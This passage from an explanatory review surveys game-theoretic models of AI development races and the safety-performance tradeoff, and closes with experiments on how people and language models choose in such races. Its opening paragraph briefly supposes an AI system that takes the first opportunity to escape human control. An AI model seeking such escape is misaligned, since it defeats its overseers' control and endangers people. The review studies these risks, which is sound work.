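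This matters much less when the total risk is small. If using the fast system for every task carries a 10 percent risk, using it for half of them carries a 5.1 percent risk, very close to the average of 5 percent. It also matters whether the risks of different tasks are independent. If the danger is that a system will take the first good opportunity to escape human control, a few tasks may give it nearly as good a chance as many, so blending removes very little risk even when the total is modest. The case for a concave frontier is therefore weaker for the disasters that most race models are about than for ordinary harms that add up across tasks.

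### Buying computing power instead of dividing a budget

Jensen and colleagues replace the fixed budget with a market in which developers buy computing power at a price r. Their production functions are p = B·X_p^β for performance and A·X_s^α·p^(−θ) for the odds of avoiding a disaster. A high θ means a large safety tax. A developer that wins without a disaster receives 1, and every developer loses d if there is a disaster. Each developer pays for its computing power whatever the outcome.

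The researchers could not solve this model with algebra, so they wrote a program that starts from trial choices, finds each developer's best reply to the others, and repeats this until the choices stop changing. They tested their claims at a finite number of parameter values and describe the claims as robust observations rather than strict mathematical results.

They find that when developers are identical, more expensive computing power raises the probability of a safe outcome if and only if θ is greater than α/β. In their main example, α and β are both 0.5, so safety and performance each have square-root returns and the threshold is θ = 1. A scaling argument helps explain the condition. If a developer multiplies both of its inputs by c, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of c^(α−θβ). At θ = 2, halving both inputs raises the odds by 41 percent, because the less capable system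 is easier to make safe and this more than offsets the reduction in safety work. At θ = 0.5, halving both lowers the odds by 16 percent. A price rise can also change the proportions in which developers use the two inputs. The numerical solution includes this effect, but the scaling argument does not.

In 2023, the evidence for these exponents was uneven. Many experiments had shown that performance follows a power law in computing power, but Jensen and colleagues found far less research on how safety scales. They cite one result that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly with size. If that means α and β are about equal, the sign of the price effect depends on whether θ is above 1, but they do not estimate θ.

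More resources can make a developer more or less safe. Redwood Research argues that a more capable developer will spend more on safety if each gain in capability is worth less to it than the last, but expects the effect to be weak because advances spread between companies. In the market model, spending more does not guarantee more safety, because a high θ can cancel the benefit. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. More resources per firm always bring forward the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence, but their effect on the risk of doom once it arrives changes sign at a critical number of firms. Beyond that number, firms race even though the expected value of succeeding is negative.

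Subsidising computing power for only one developer can reduce or increase safety, depending on the size of the subsidy. In Jensen and colleagues' simulations with two developers, a small subsidy reduces safety unless θ is low. With a large enough subsidy, the rival can hardly compete and the favoured developer can both win and be safe, so the probability of a safe outcome approaches 1. This result depends on the prize being fixed. A developer that also valued better performance for its own sake might use the extra computing power to improve performance instead of safety.

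In the market model, diminishing returns in both activities do not guarantee a concave frontier once performance makes safety harder. For a developer with one unit of computing power, and with α = β = 0.5, θ = 1 and A = B = 1, raising the probability of avoiding disaster from 0 to 1 in four equal steps lowers performance by 5, 24, 39 and 32 percent of its maximum. The frontier is concave at first but becomes convex near full safety. With an additive payoff, a developer on this frontier could jump from a high level of partial safety to full safety. Jensen and colleagues' payoff is multiplicative, however, so both ends of the frontier are unattractive whatever its shape, because a developer with no performance cannot win and one that is certain to cause a disaster cannot collect the prize.

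## Why race payoffs can produce partial safety even on a straight line

Several well-known race models use a multiplicative payoff, in which a developer benefits from the prize only if its AI is safe. Replacing the additive payoff with this one is enough to produce partial safety on a straight frontier.

Take the earlier race between two developers, in the version where a lead of 0.5 guarantees victory. With the additive payoff and a prize of 12, it had no equilibrium in fixed choices. Suppose now that s is the probability that the winner's AI works without a disaster, and that a developer receives the prize V if it wins safely and nothing otherwise. Against a rival at half safety, a developer at safety level s wins with probability 1 − s, so its payoff is

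U = V·s(1 − s).

One factor rises linearly with s and the other falls linearly. Their product is zero at s = 0 and s = 1 and highest at s = 0.5. If one developer chooses half safety, the other's best reply is therefore half safety too, so both choosing it is an equilibrium.

The size of the prize does not affect this choice, because V multiplies the whole payoff. In the additive race, a prize above V* made both developers drop all precautions. Here, a prize ten times as large leaves them at half safety, because a disaster would also destroy ten times as much. A larger prize changes a developer's choice only if something else is at stake, such as harm from a disaster beyond the loss of the prize, or a business that would survive losing the race.

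### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong and colleagues published the earliest of these models as a technical report in 2013 and in a journal in 2016. Each of n teams has a capability c, equally likely to be any value from 0 to μ. Each team chooses its safety level s, and the team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. Each unit of safety therefore lowers performance by one unit, whatever the team's level of safety.

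The winner's AI is safe with probability s. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The parameter μ sets how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. If μ is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that cutting safety rarely changes who wins.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Since all teams are in the same position, they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team then cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

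- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. In those extra cases it gets s from its own victory instead of (1 − e)s from a rival's, so it gains es each time. The expected gain is ε·es/μ.
- In the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n, its AI is less likely to be safe by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

The gain and the loss are equal when

s = μ/(en).

If this is above 1, the teams choose full safety. With μ = e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams choose 0.2.

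A team loses the same amount for each unit of safety it cuts, whatever level it starts from, but it gains less as s falls because winning with an unsafe AI is worth little. With two teams and μ = e = 1, cutting safety by 0.01 loses a team 0.005. The same cut also gains it 0.005 if both teams start at s = 0.5, but only 0.0025 if both start at s = 0.25. The teams therefore stop undercutting each other well before safety reaches zero.

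The table gives one team's payoff for five safety levels when its rival is at 0.5.

| Own safety | Chance of winning | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.719 | 0.180 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.211 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Dropping all precautions gives the team its best chance of winning and its lowest payoff.

Extra teams lower safety because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to care whether its own AI would be safe. A team with four equal rivals, for example, wins only one time in five. Extra teams don't make performance more useful, since a unit of it adds 1/μ to a team's chance of winning however many rivals it has. Halving enmity doubles the safety level, up to the maximum of 1. At e = 0.5, teams choose full safety in a two-team race and a safety level of 0.4 in a five-team race.

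Armstrong and colleagues find that a team that knows its own capability x but not its rivals' chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. With two teams (n = 2) at full enmity (e = 1), each team's safety level is half its capability. More capable teams take more precautions because they will probably win anyway.

When all capabilities are public, the lead-over-enmity rule from the first section applies, and the leader's safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity. If the leader is at safety level s, the runner-up has to go down to s − Δ to catch up. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up gains by overtaking only if s is above Δ/e, so the leader can choose a safety level up to Δ/e without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, for example, the leader's safety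 level is 0.5. The runner-up would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to catch up, and winning would then be worth 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win.

The teams choose partial safety in all three cases, but how much they choose depends on what they know about capabilities. With two teams and μ = e = 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent when nobody knows any capability and 67 percent in each of the other two cases. With five teams, these probabilities rise to 80 percent and 83 percent.

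### The condition for a single peak

The payoff in these examples rises to one peak and then falls. To see when this happens more generally, take the logarithm of the payoff U = s·q, where q is the chance of winning:

log U = log s + log q.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without moving the peak. If both terms are concave, so is their sum, and a concave function can't have two separate peaks. A quantity whose logarithm is concave is called log-concave. If such a quantity rises with safety, each equal step in safety raises it by a smaller percentage than the last, and if it falls with safety, each step lowers it by a larger percentage.

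The chance of safety is log-concave, so equal increases raise it by a smaller percentage when it is already high. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles it, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it by only 12.5 percent. The developer adds precautions until the next one would lower its chance of winning by the same percentage as it raises its chance of safety.

On a straight frontier, the logistic contest satisfies the condition too. Its curve bends upward while a developer trails, but each extra unit of performance raises the chance of winning by a smaller percentage than the last. With a multiplicative payoff, even a developer that is far behind therefore has a single best level of safety. That level is never zero, because an AI with no safety is certain to cause a disaster and so is worth nothing to the developer.

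Enmity below 1 makes the payoff more complicated without changing this result. With one rival, j, the payoff of developer i equals

(1 − e)s_j + q_i·[s_i − (1 − e)s_j].

The developer can't affect the first term, and the bracket is linear in its own safety. The bracket also sets a minimum safety level, because a developer whose safety is below (1 − e)s_j would rather see its rival win. For example, if enmity is 0.4 and the rival's safety is 0.5, the developer never chooses a safety level below 0.3.

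Gan models a lab's payoff as the chance that the industry survives multiplied by the lab's discounted stake, which includes its expected share of the prize. If one lab delays its arrival by a month at the three-lab equilibrium, the chance of survival rises by about 2.75 percent of its current value. The lab's stake falls by the same percentage, which offsets the gain. Of that fall, 0.25 percentage points come from waiting longer for the payoff and 2.5 from worse odds of winning the prize.

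When the condition holds, the payoff has only one peak, so a developer's best choice also cannot jump from one peak to another. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a payoff that fails it may still have a single peak. It also does not guarantee partial safety, because the peak may be at full safety. Like the corner argument, it assumes developers can choose intermediate levels.

### A second worked example

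The ratio contest makes it easy to compare different degrees of competition. Suppose that each of n developers is on the frontier p = 1 − s and wins with probability

q_i = p_i^r / Σ_j p_j^r,

where r is decisiveness. A safe victory is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. A small increase in safety, ds, raises a developer's chance of safety by the fraction ds/s. It lowers performance by the fraction ds/(1 − s), which lowers the chance of winning by r(1 − q) times as much. When all developers make the same choice, q is 1/n, and setting the two fractions equal gives

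s = n/(n + r(n − 1)).

| Developers | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Very many | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Safety falls as the contest becomes more decisive, but it stays above zero at any finite r. Adding developers lowers safety much less than in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where it approaches zero as n grows. The difference comes from their assumption about luck, which puts an upper limit on capabilities. In a large field, the best teams therefore cluster just below that limit, and a tiny gain in performance can beat many of them at once. In the ratio contest, a 1 percent gain in performance never raises the chance of winning by more than about r percent, however many rivals there are.

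The developers in this example never choose full safety either, because it would leave them with no performance. If full safety lowers performance by only k, so that p = 1 − ks, the formula for s is divided by k. With two developers and r = 1, they choose a safety level of 0.83 when k = 0.8, and full safety when k is two thirds or less.

With these race payoffs, curving the frontier changes how much safety developers choose, but they still choose partial safety. Suppose p = (1 − s)^g, which is concave when g is below 1 and convex when g is above 1. Since the contest raises p to the power r, the frontier's exponent multiplies r. Two developers with r = 1 choose a safety level of 0.8 when g = 0.5, 0.67 when g = 1 and 0.5 when g = 2. On the same g = 2 frontier, a developer with an additive payoff preferred both full safety and no safety to half safety.

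The more concave frontiers lead to more safety in this example. In an August 2023 manuscript of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues call it restrictive to assume that safety reduces performance linearly. They cite a 2021 model by Trager and colleagues in which states also choose more safety when the tradeoff is more concave.

### Letting luck decide more of the race

In the version of their paper published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the straight-line frontier and the multiplicative payoff of Armstrong and colleagues but add luck through the logistic contest. As decisiveness, m, grows without limit, their model reproduces the earlier model's results for public capabilities. The trailing state's safety level becomes 1 − e times the leader's, the minimum described above.

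For finite m there is no general formula when capabilities are public, but the case of two equal rivals is simple. Each wins half the time, and a small cut in safety, ε, raises a rival's chance of winning by mε/4. The expected gain is es·mε/4 and the expected loss is ε/2. They are equal at

s = 2/(em),

and both rivals choose full safety if this is above 1. At full enmity, safety is therefore 1 for any m up to 2, then 0.91 at m = 2.2, 0.5 at m = 4 and 0.2 at m = 10. The graph of safety against decisiveness has a kink at m = 2, where it turns from flat to falling, but no jump. Halving enmity moves the kink to m = 4.

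When luck helps decide the race, publishing capabilities can make it safer. For μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated that public capabilities are safer than private ones when m is below about 6, and private ones are safer above that. When capabilities are public, most of the danger comes from close races. As m falls and luck matters more, close rivals gain less from cutting safety and quickly restore their precautions. When capabilities are private, the danger comes from weak developers taking risks, and their choices respond less to m. A race in which no state knows even its own capability is never riskier than one with private capabilities.

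Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens when the loser's work can cause a disaster. They give the winner's precautions a weight γ and the loser's a weight 1 − γ, with γ between 0.5 and 1. If states don't know their capabilities, partial safety falls in proportion to

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e).

At full enmity, moving from γ = 1 to γ = 0.5 halves the safety each state chooses. Part of each state's precautions then protects only its rival's victory, which a state at full enmity doesn't value. Weakening the link between a developer's own safety and the value of its own victory therefore reduces safety but doesn't by itself bring it to zero.

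Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate rising decisiveness with the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast accurately how long its bombs would take. It greatly increased funding and later went ahead with the Trinity test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The case fits the model only loosely, because open publication is better evidence of how much secrecy scientists wanted than of how carefully they worked, and because enmity between the rivals rose over the same years.

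### When careless work may still turn out safe

A multiplicative payoff rules out zero safety only if an AI built without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Suppose instead that careless work is safe with probability σ, and that precautions raise this in a straight line to 1. The winner's AI is then safe with probability σ + (1 − σ)s. In the ratio contest with two developers and r = 1, the equilibrium is

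s = (2 − 3σ)/(3(1 − σ)),

or zero if σ is two thirds or more.

| Chance that careless work is safe (σ) | Chosen precautions (s) | Chance that the winner's AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 |

As σ rises, the developers gradually cut their precautions to zero. Before that point, a technology that is safer to begin with does not make the outcome safer, because they cut precautions by exactly enough to cancel the improvement. For general n and r, they take none once σ reaches n/(n + r(n − 1)), the safety level they would choose if careless work were never safe. A more decisive contest (higher r) lowers this threshold, so it can also lead developers to take no precautions. At σ = 0.5, two developers choose precautions of 0.33 when r = 1, 0.14 when r = 1.5 and none when r is 2 or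 more.

The exact cancellation occurs in the ratio contest but not in the logistic contest. In the logistic contest with two equal rivals, full enmity and m = 4, raising σ from 0 to 0.2 lowers precautions from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance of a safe outcome falls from 50 to 40 percent. Full precautions still reduce performance by one unit but now add only 0.8 to the chance of safety, so each point of safety requires giving up more performance.

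In Gan's model, by contrast, labs offset only part of an improvement in safety research. Making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept their research share at 50 percent. But they raise the share to 61 percent, which brings the probability back up to 66 percent. At the maximum research share, which labs reach when four or five compete, the probability of catastrophe is 81 percent, and the remaining 19 percent chance of survival is enough to make the prize worth racing for.

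*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) describes a different way that developers can end up taking no precautions. Developers choose how far to loosen the restrictions on their technology, and the least restrained developer alone determines the risk of a catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, a ratio contest decides the winner. A catastrophe is worth −1 to everyone, losing is worth 0, and winning is worth π.

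A developer that is more cautious than the least restrained one lowers its own chance of winning without reducing the risk at all. Polborn therefore finds that, in any equilibrium in fixed choices, all developers choose the same level of restraint, even if they value victory differently. A complete lack of restraint is always one of the equilibria, because no developer can make the outcome safer alone. Equilibria with partial restraint may exist alongside it. They require

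r·π(N − 1) / (N(N + π)) ≤ ε,

where N is the number of developers, π is the value of winning to the developer that wants it most, and ε is the percentage by which loosening restrictions by 1 percent lowers the chance of survival. Polborn assumes that even an unrestrained technology might be safe, so ε can't grow without limit. If the contest is decisive enough, no partial restraint satisfies the condition, even if all developers value victory far less than they fear a catastrophe.

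Unusually, adding developers can lower the risk here. Suppose the risk rises in a straight line from zero to 50 percent as developers loosen restrictions, and that π = 0.5 and r = 1. In the safest equilibrium, the risk is 9 percent with two developers and 4 percent with ten. A developer that loosens its restrictions beyond the common level bears all of the added danger, but its chance of winning is smaller when it has more rivals. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a developer's lack of safety matters only if it wins, so extra rivals also reduce its reason for caution. By Polborn's condition, two developers are the most dangerous number whenever the value of winning is less than the harm from a catastrophe. For larger prizes, the most dangerous number is higher, but beyond some point additional developers still make the condition easier to meet.

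When r is above 10 in this example, the only equilibrium in fixed choices is no restraint, with a 50 percent risk. The multiplicative payoff does not prevent this, because careless work is safe half the time and one developer's caution can't make up for another's lack of it.

### Sharing a budget among more firms

In later work with Polborn, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more competitors make the race more dangerous, even though the industry's total computing power, staff and other resources stay fixed. According to an account by the authors' university, UChicago Harris (2026), each firm uses a larger share of its resources for speed and a smaller share for safety as more firms enter. Firms are thus predicted to respond to entry by changing how they divide their resources rather than by switching from full safety to none.

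In the university's account, Dziuda explains why firms in a crowded industry race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) even when its expected value is negative. A firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose, as an invented example, that any firm's AGI has a 40 percent chance of being safe, that a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, and that a catastrophe gives everyone a payoff of −1. A firm's own AGI then has an expected value of −0.2 to that firm, while a rival's has an expected value of −0.6. The firm would stop everyone from building AGI if it could, but if somebody is going to build it anyway, the firm would rather be the one to do it.

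This also means a firm can favour rules that bind the whole industry while continuing to race. In the same account, Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support regulation because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

If a single firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors also slow down, according to the university's account, and all of them can end up better off. The labs in Gan's model do not always respond this way. When they start with equal research shares, a small cut by one lab makes its rivals slow down if the prize is large relative to the rest of their stake, and speed up if it is small. With three labs, the dividing line is a prize three times the rest of each lab's stake. This is Gan's baseline, so a small cut there has no effect on the rivals. A larger cut makes them slow down, but only part of the way.

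## When safety comes only in steps: two-choice models and experiments

In most of the models so far, developers could choose any level of safety. Other race models offer only two options, such as "safe" and "unsafe", so every developer ends up at one extreme or the other, whatever the shape of the frontier. The two options are two points on a graph, and a straight line, a concave curve and a convex curve can all pass through both. A developer's choice depends on how much performance it gives up with the safe option and how much risk it avoids.

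For simplicity, researchers often give developers only two choices, but a developer's real choice can also be all-or-nothing when a precaution does little until it is complete.

### A threshold in the benefits of safety

Suppose two developers face the linear tradeoff p = 1 − s, and a security system works only if s is at least 0.5. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability 0.95 if the winner's s meets that threshold, and with probability 0.6 otherwise. As in the earlier ratio contest, developer i wins with probability p_i^r / Σ_j p_j^r, a safe victory is worth 1, and any other outcome is worth 0.

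The developers may choose any safety level, but only 0 and 0.5 are worth choosing. A level of 0.3 lowers performance without being any safer than 0, and the same is true of 0.8 compared with 0.5. A careful developer (s = 0.5) has a performance of 0.5, and a careless one (s = 0) has a performance of 1. The table gives a developer's payoff for each combination.

| Decisiveness | Careful, rival careful | Careless, rival careful | Careful, rival careless | Careless, rival careless |
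|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 0.475 | 0.400 | 0.317 | 0.300 |
| r = 1.5 | 0.475 | 0.443 | 0.248 | 0.300 |
| r = 2 | 0.475 | 0.480 | 0.190 | 0.300 |

Whatever its rival does, each developer does better by being careful at r = 1 and by being careless at r = 2. At r = 1.5, each does better by matching its rival, so there are two equilibria.

A careless developer beats a careful one with probability 2^r/(1 + 2^r). Both being careful is therefore an equilibrium as long as 0.6 × 2^r/(1 + 2^r) is at most 0.475, which holds until r reaches about 1.93. Both being careless is an equilibrium when 0.95/(1 + 2^r) is at most 0.3, which holds once r reaches about 1.12. If competition tightens slowly and the developers stay careful as long as they can, safety remains at 0.5 until r passes 1.93, then drops straight to 0. It can drop earlier if each developer starts to expect the other to be careless.

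The threshold causes this drop. Suppose instead that the chance of avoiding disaster rises in a straight line from 0.6 at s = 0 to 0.95 at s = 0.5, then stays at 0.95, with everything else unchanged.

| Decisiveness | Safety level, gradual benefit | Safety level, threshold | Chance of a safe outcome, gradual benefit | Chance of a safe outcome, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
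| r = 1 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| r = 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 or 0 | 0.74 | 0.95 or 0.60 |
| r = 2 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| r = 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With a gradual benefit, safety falls continuously from r = 0.74 and reaches zero at r = 2.33. The threshold makes the fall sudden, but it also protects safety while competition is mild. At r = 1, a developer would prefer to cut its precautions slightly, but the threshold makes a slight cut as dangerous as dropping them all. A company's rule to release a model only if it passes certain tests can work similarly.

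A concave frontier would move the jump but not make it gradual. On the frontier p = 1 − 0.8s², half safety leaves performance at 0.8 instead of 0.5. The developers still choose between safety levels of 0 and 0.5, but because half safety now reduces performance less, both being careful is an equilibrium up to an r of about 6.0, and both being careless is an equilibrium from about 3.5 upward.

### Safe or unsafe in every round

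Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, describe a race as a series of development rounds. In each round, a team is either safe or unsafe. Unsafe work costs less and is v times as fast as safe work. The teams share a benefit in every round, and the first to finish receives a much larger prize. An unsafe team may suffer a setback and lose all its earnings. The probability of a setback is ρ if the team is unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower if it is unsafe less often.

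Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread as players copy those who do better. Each of their 100 players follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe (starting safe, then copying the rival's previous move).

When the final prize matters far more than the benefits along the way, the payoffs are simple. Let the prize be worth 1 per unit of time to a team that finishes at normal speed. Two safe teams then get 1/2 each, and two unsafe teams get v(1 − ρ)/2 each. If an unsafe team meets a safe one, the unsafe team gets v(1 − ρ) and the safe team gets almost nothing. Safety is therefore better for everyone when

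ρ > 1 − 1/v.

Safe behaviour spreads more easily than unsafe behaviour only if it does better against an even mixture of the two. This requires 1/2 to be greater than v(1 − ρ) + v(1 − ρ)/2, or

ρ > 1 − 1/(3v).

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where teams would all be better off if all were safe, but unsafe play takes over. At a risk of 0.6, for example, two safe teams get 0.5 each and two unsafe teams get 0.3 each, but an unsafe team facing a safe rival gets 0.6.

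In the dilemma zone, a team gains by being unsafe against a safe rival only up to a risk of 0.67. Between 0.67 and 0.78, being unsafe lowers its payoff, for example from 0.5 to 0.45 at a risk of 0.7. In this range, everyone being safe and everyone being unsafe are both equilibria of the two-choice game. Imitation favours the unsafe equilibrium because a safe team that meets an unsafe rival loses almost everything. With five teams, the upper limit of the zone rises from 0.78 to 0.94 because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

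When the finish is far away and the benefits along the way matter most, the dilemma can reverse. Safe strategies then spread even at some risks low enough that everyone would earn more by being unsafe. The speed advantage hardly matters here, and the chance that someone detects unsafe work matters more.

### A moratorium or a race

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a state would gain from pausing work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields. In their model, each of two states either pauses, with a safety level of 1, or races, with a safety level of 0.85. The lower level represents a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, which they base on surveys of AI researchers. They argue that limiting states to two options is realistic because governments make such decisions in broad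 terms.

The model uses the logistic contest. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −C to each state, where C may be much greater than 1. A paused state can still win, so two paused states are in effect still racing, but more slowly and safely.

Suppose the states are evenly matched, enmity is full and decisiveness is 10. A racing state then beats a paused one 82 percent of the time. By the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, a state will pause if C is above about 1.6 when its rival pauses, but only if C is above about 8.9 when its rival races. Between these values, there is one equilibrium in which both states pause and another in which both race, and the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. If one state instead leads by 0.2 and C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

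The two equilibria come from the limited options. If evenly matched states can choose any safety level, the same payoffs give

s = 2(1 + C)/(em),

up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity and m is decisiveness. With the numbers above, this is 0.2(1 + C).

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Two options | Any safety level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race at 0.85 | Both choose 0.4 |
| 3 | Both pause or both race | Both choose 0.8 |
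| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both choose 1 |
| 10 | Both pause | Both choose 1 |

At C = 3, if one state pauses, the other would lower its payoff from 0.50 to 0.33 by cutting its safety to 0.85, so the pause looks stable. But cutting safety only to 0.98 would raise its payoff to 0.506. Its rival could then gain by going a little lower, and so on down to 0.8. At C = 5, small changes pay off in the direction of more safety. If both states race at 0.85, one that paused fully would lower its payoff from −0.33 to −0.43, but one that raised its safety to 0.9 would improve its payoff slightly, to −0.32. Two-option models can therefore make both a pause and a race look more stable than they would be if small changes were possible.

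Roussel and colleagues suggest a third option, in which a state continues development but pays more attention to safety, and expect it to be the best choice only in a narrow "Goldilocks-zone". The calculation supports this, since the states choose a level between 0.85 and 1 only when C is between 3.25 and 4. But at lower values of C, they choose less safety than a racing state has in the two-option model (0.85).

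### A few versions of a technology

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that choose among a few versions of a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a less capable version that it understands better, if it has one. Knowledge grows by chance over time, and a state at the highest of three knowledge levels can deploy without risk. Waiting therefore makes a state safer, but it also gives the rival a chance to win first. A disaster is worth −1 to both states, while a state's own victory is worth 0 to it and its rival's victory is worth −e.

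In Stafford and colleagues' low-enmity example, e is 0.3, one state starts a level ahead, and each deployment of the less capable version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. They then vary the full-implementation risk, the risk of deploying the most capable version. When there are several equilibria, they report the least dangerous one.

| Full-implementation risk | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up |
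|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Most capable version | Most capable version | Most capable version |
| About 17% to 20% | Less capable version | Waits | Most capable version |
| Above about 20% | Waits | Waits | Less capable version |

Within each of the first two rows, the total risk of disaster over the whole race rises with the full-implementation risk. In the last row it stays flat, because the states no longer deploy the most capable version while it is dangerous. The total risk drops each time the states move down a row, and a safety improvement moves them back up. Suppose researchers reduce the full-implementation risk from 21 to 16 percent. A state that would have waited, or used the version with a 5 percent risk, now deploys the one with a 16 percent risk. Because the states use the safer technology more recklessly, the total risk can rise. Economists call this risk compensation.

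The same thing happens in the threshold example. At r = 1.5, both developers being careful is an equilibrium, and the winner's AI is safe with probability 0.95. If careless work becomes safer, avoiding disaster with probability 0.65 instead of 0.6, a developer with a careful rival gets 0.480 from being careless and 0.475 from being careful. Both then become careless, and the chance of a safe outcome falls from 0.95 to 0.65. In the earlier ratio contest, where safety was divisible, developers cut their precautions by just enough to cancel such an improvement, but developers who can only move in large steps can cut them by far more.

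*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that when enmity is high and the laggard is capable enough to have a chance of winning, total risk falls if the laggard catches up. While behind, the laggard can compete only with the most capable version of its AI, which it barely understands. Once it has caught up, it can compete with a version it understands better. By contrast, when capabilities are public in Armstrong and colleagues' model, close races are the most dangerous.

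### People in a safe-or-unsafe race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (July 2026) reported how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and matched them in pairs. Each player ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more immediately. Against a safe rival, it earned 2.4 units and Safe earned 1. Against an unsafe rival, it earned 2 and Safe earned 0.6.

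The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end received 100 units, worth £2, and tied players received 50 each. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, depending on the group.

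As a benchmark, Fernández Domingos and Han calculated the payoffs for players who are always safe or always unsafe, using the expected length of nine rounds.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 0.6 | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 0.9 | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is above about 0.515, it is an equilibrium for both players to be safe, because a player who switches to unsafe gets less than the 59 from staying safe. It is also an equilibrium for both to be unsafe when the maximum risk is below about 0.921, because a player who switches to safe gets only 5.4. Two of the three groups fall between these values, where both equilibria exist, so the benchmark does not predict how their behaviour should differ.

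From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time at a maximum risk of 0.1, and 56 percent of the time at both 0.6 and 0.9. Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between 0.6 and 0.9, a comparison they had planned in advance. Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

The higher rate at 0.1 is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers added that group later, after seeing how people behaved in the other two. It also had a larger share of South Africans (69 percent, compared with 23 percent at 0.6 and 43 percent at 0.9). The difference in rates is barely significant in a direct comparison, and not significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

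The study's title refers to an effect found in unplanned analyses. When both players had just been safe, each step by which a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who had fallen behind took more risks. The effect is just significant in the fullest analysis (p = 0.048), but not when the player's first-round choice is left out (p = 0.11). After a player's own unsafe choice, the pattern reversed slightly, with players who were ahead more likely to be unsafe again.

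The rival's last move was a better predictor. In the fullest analysis, an unsafe move by the rival raised a player's odds of making an unsafe choice by about 80 percent. This effect also shrank, to about 30 percent, in a separate analysis that gave each pair its own underlying tendency to be unsafe, so part of the apparent imitation may reflect differences between pairs. Every player had one rival and the same prize, so the experiment can't show how people respond to tighter competition.

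### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven AI language models play the same two-player game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17 percent of the time, and its GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22 and 33 percent of the time, and Google's three Gemini models between 73 and 83 percent.

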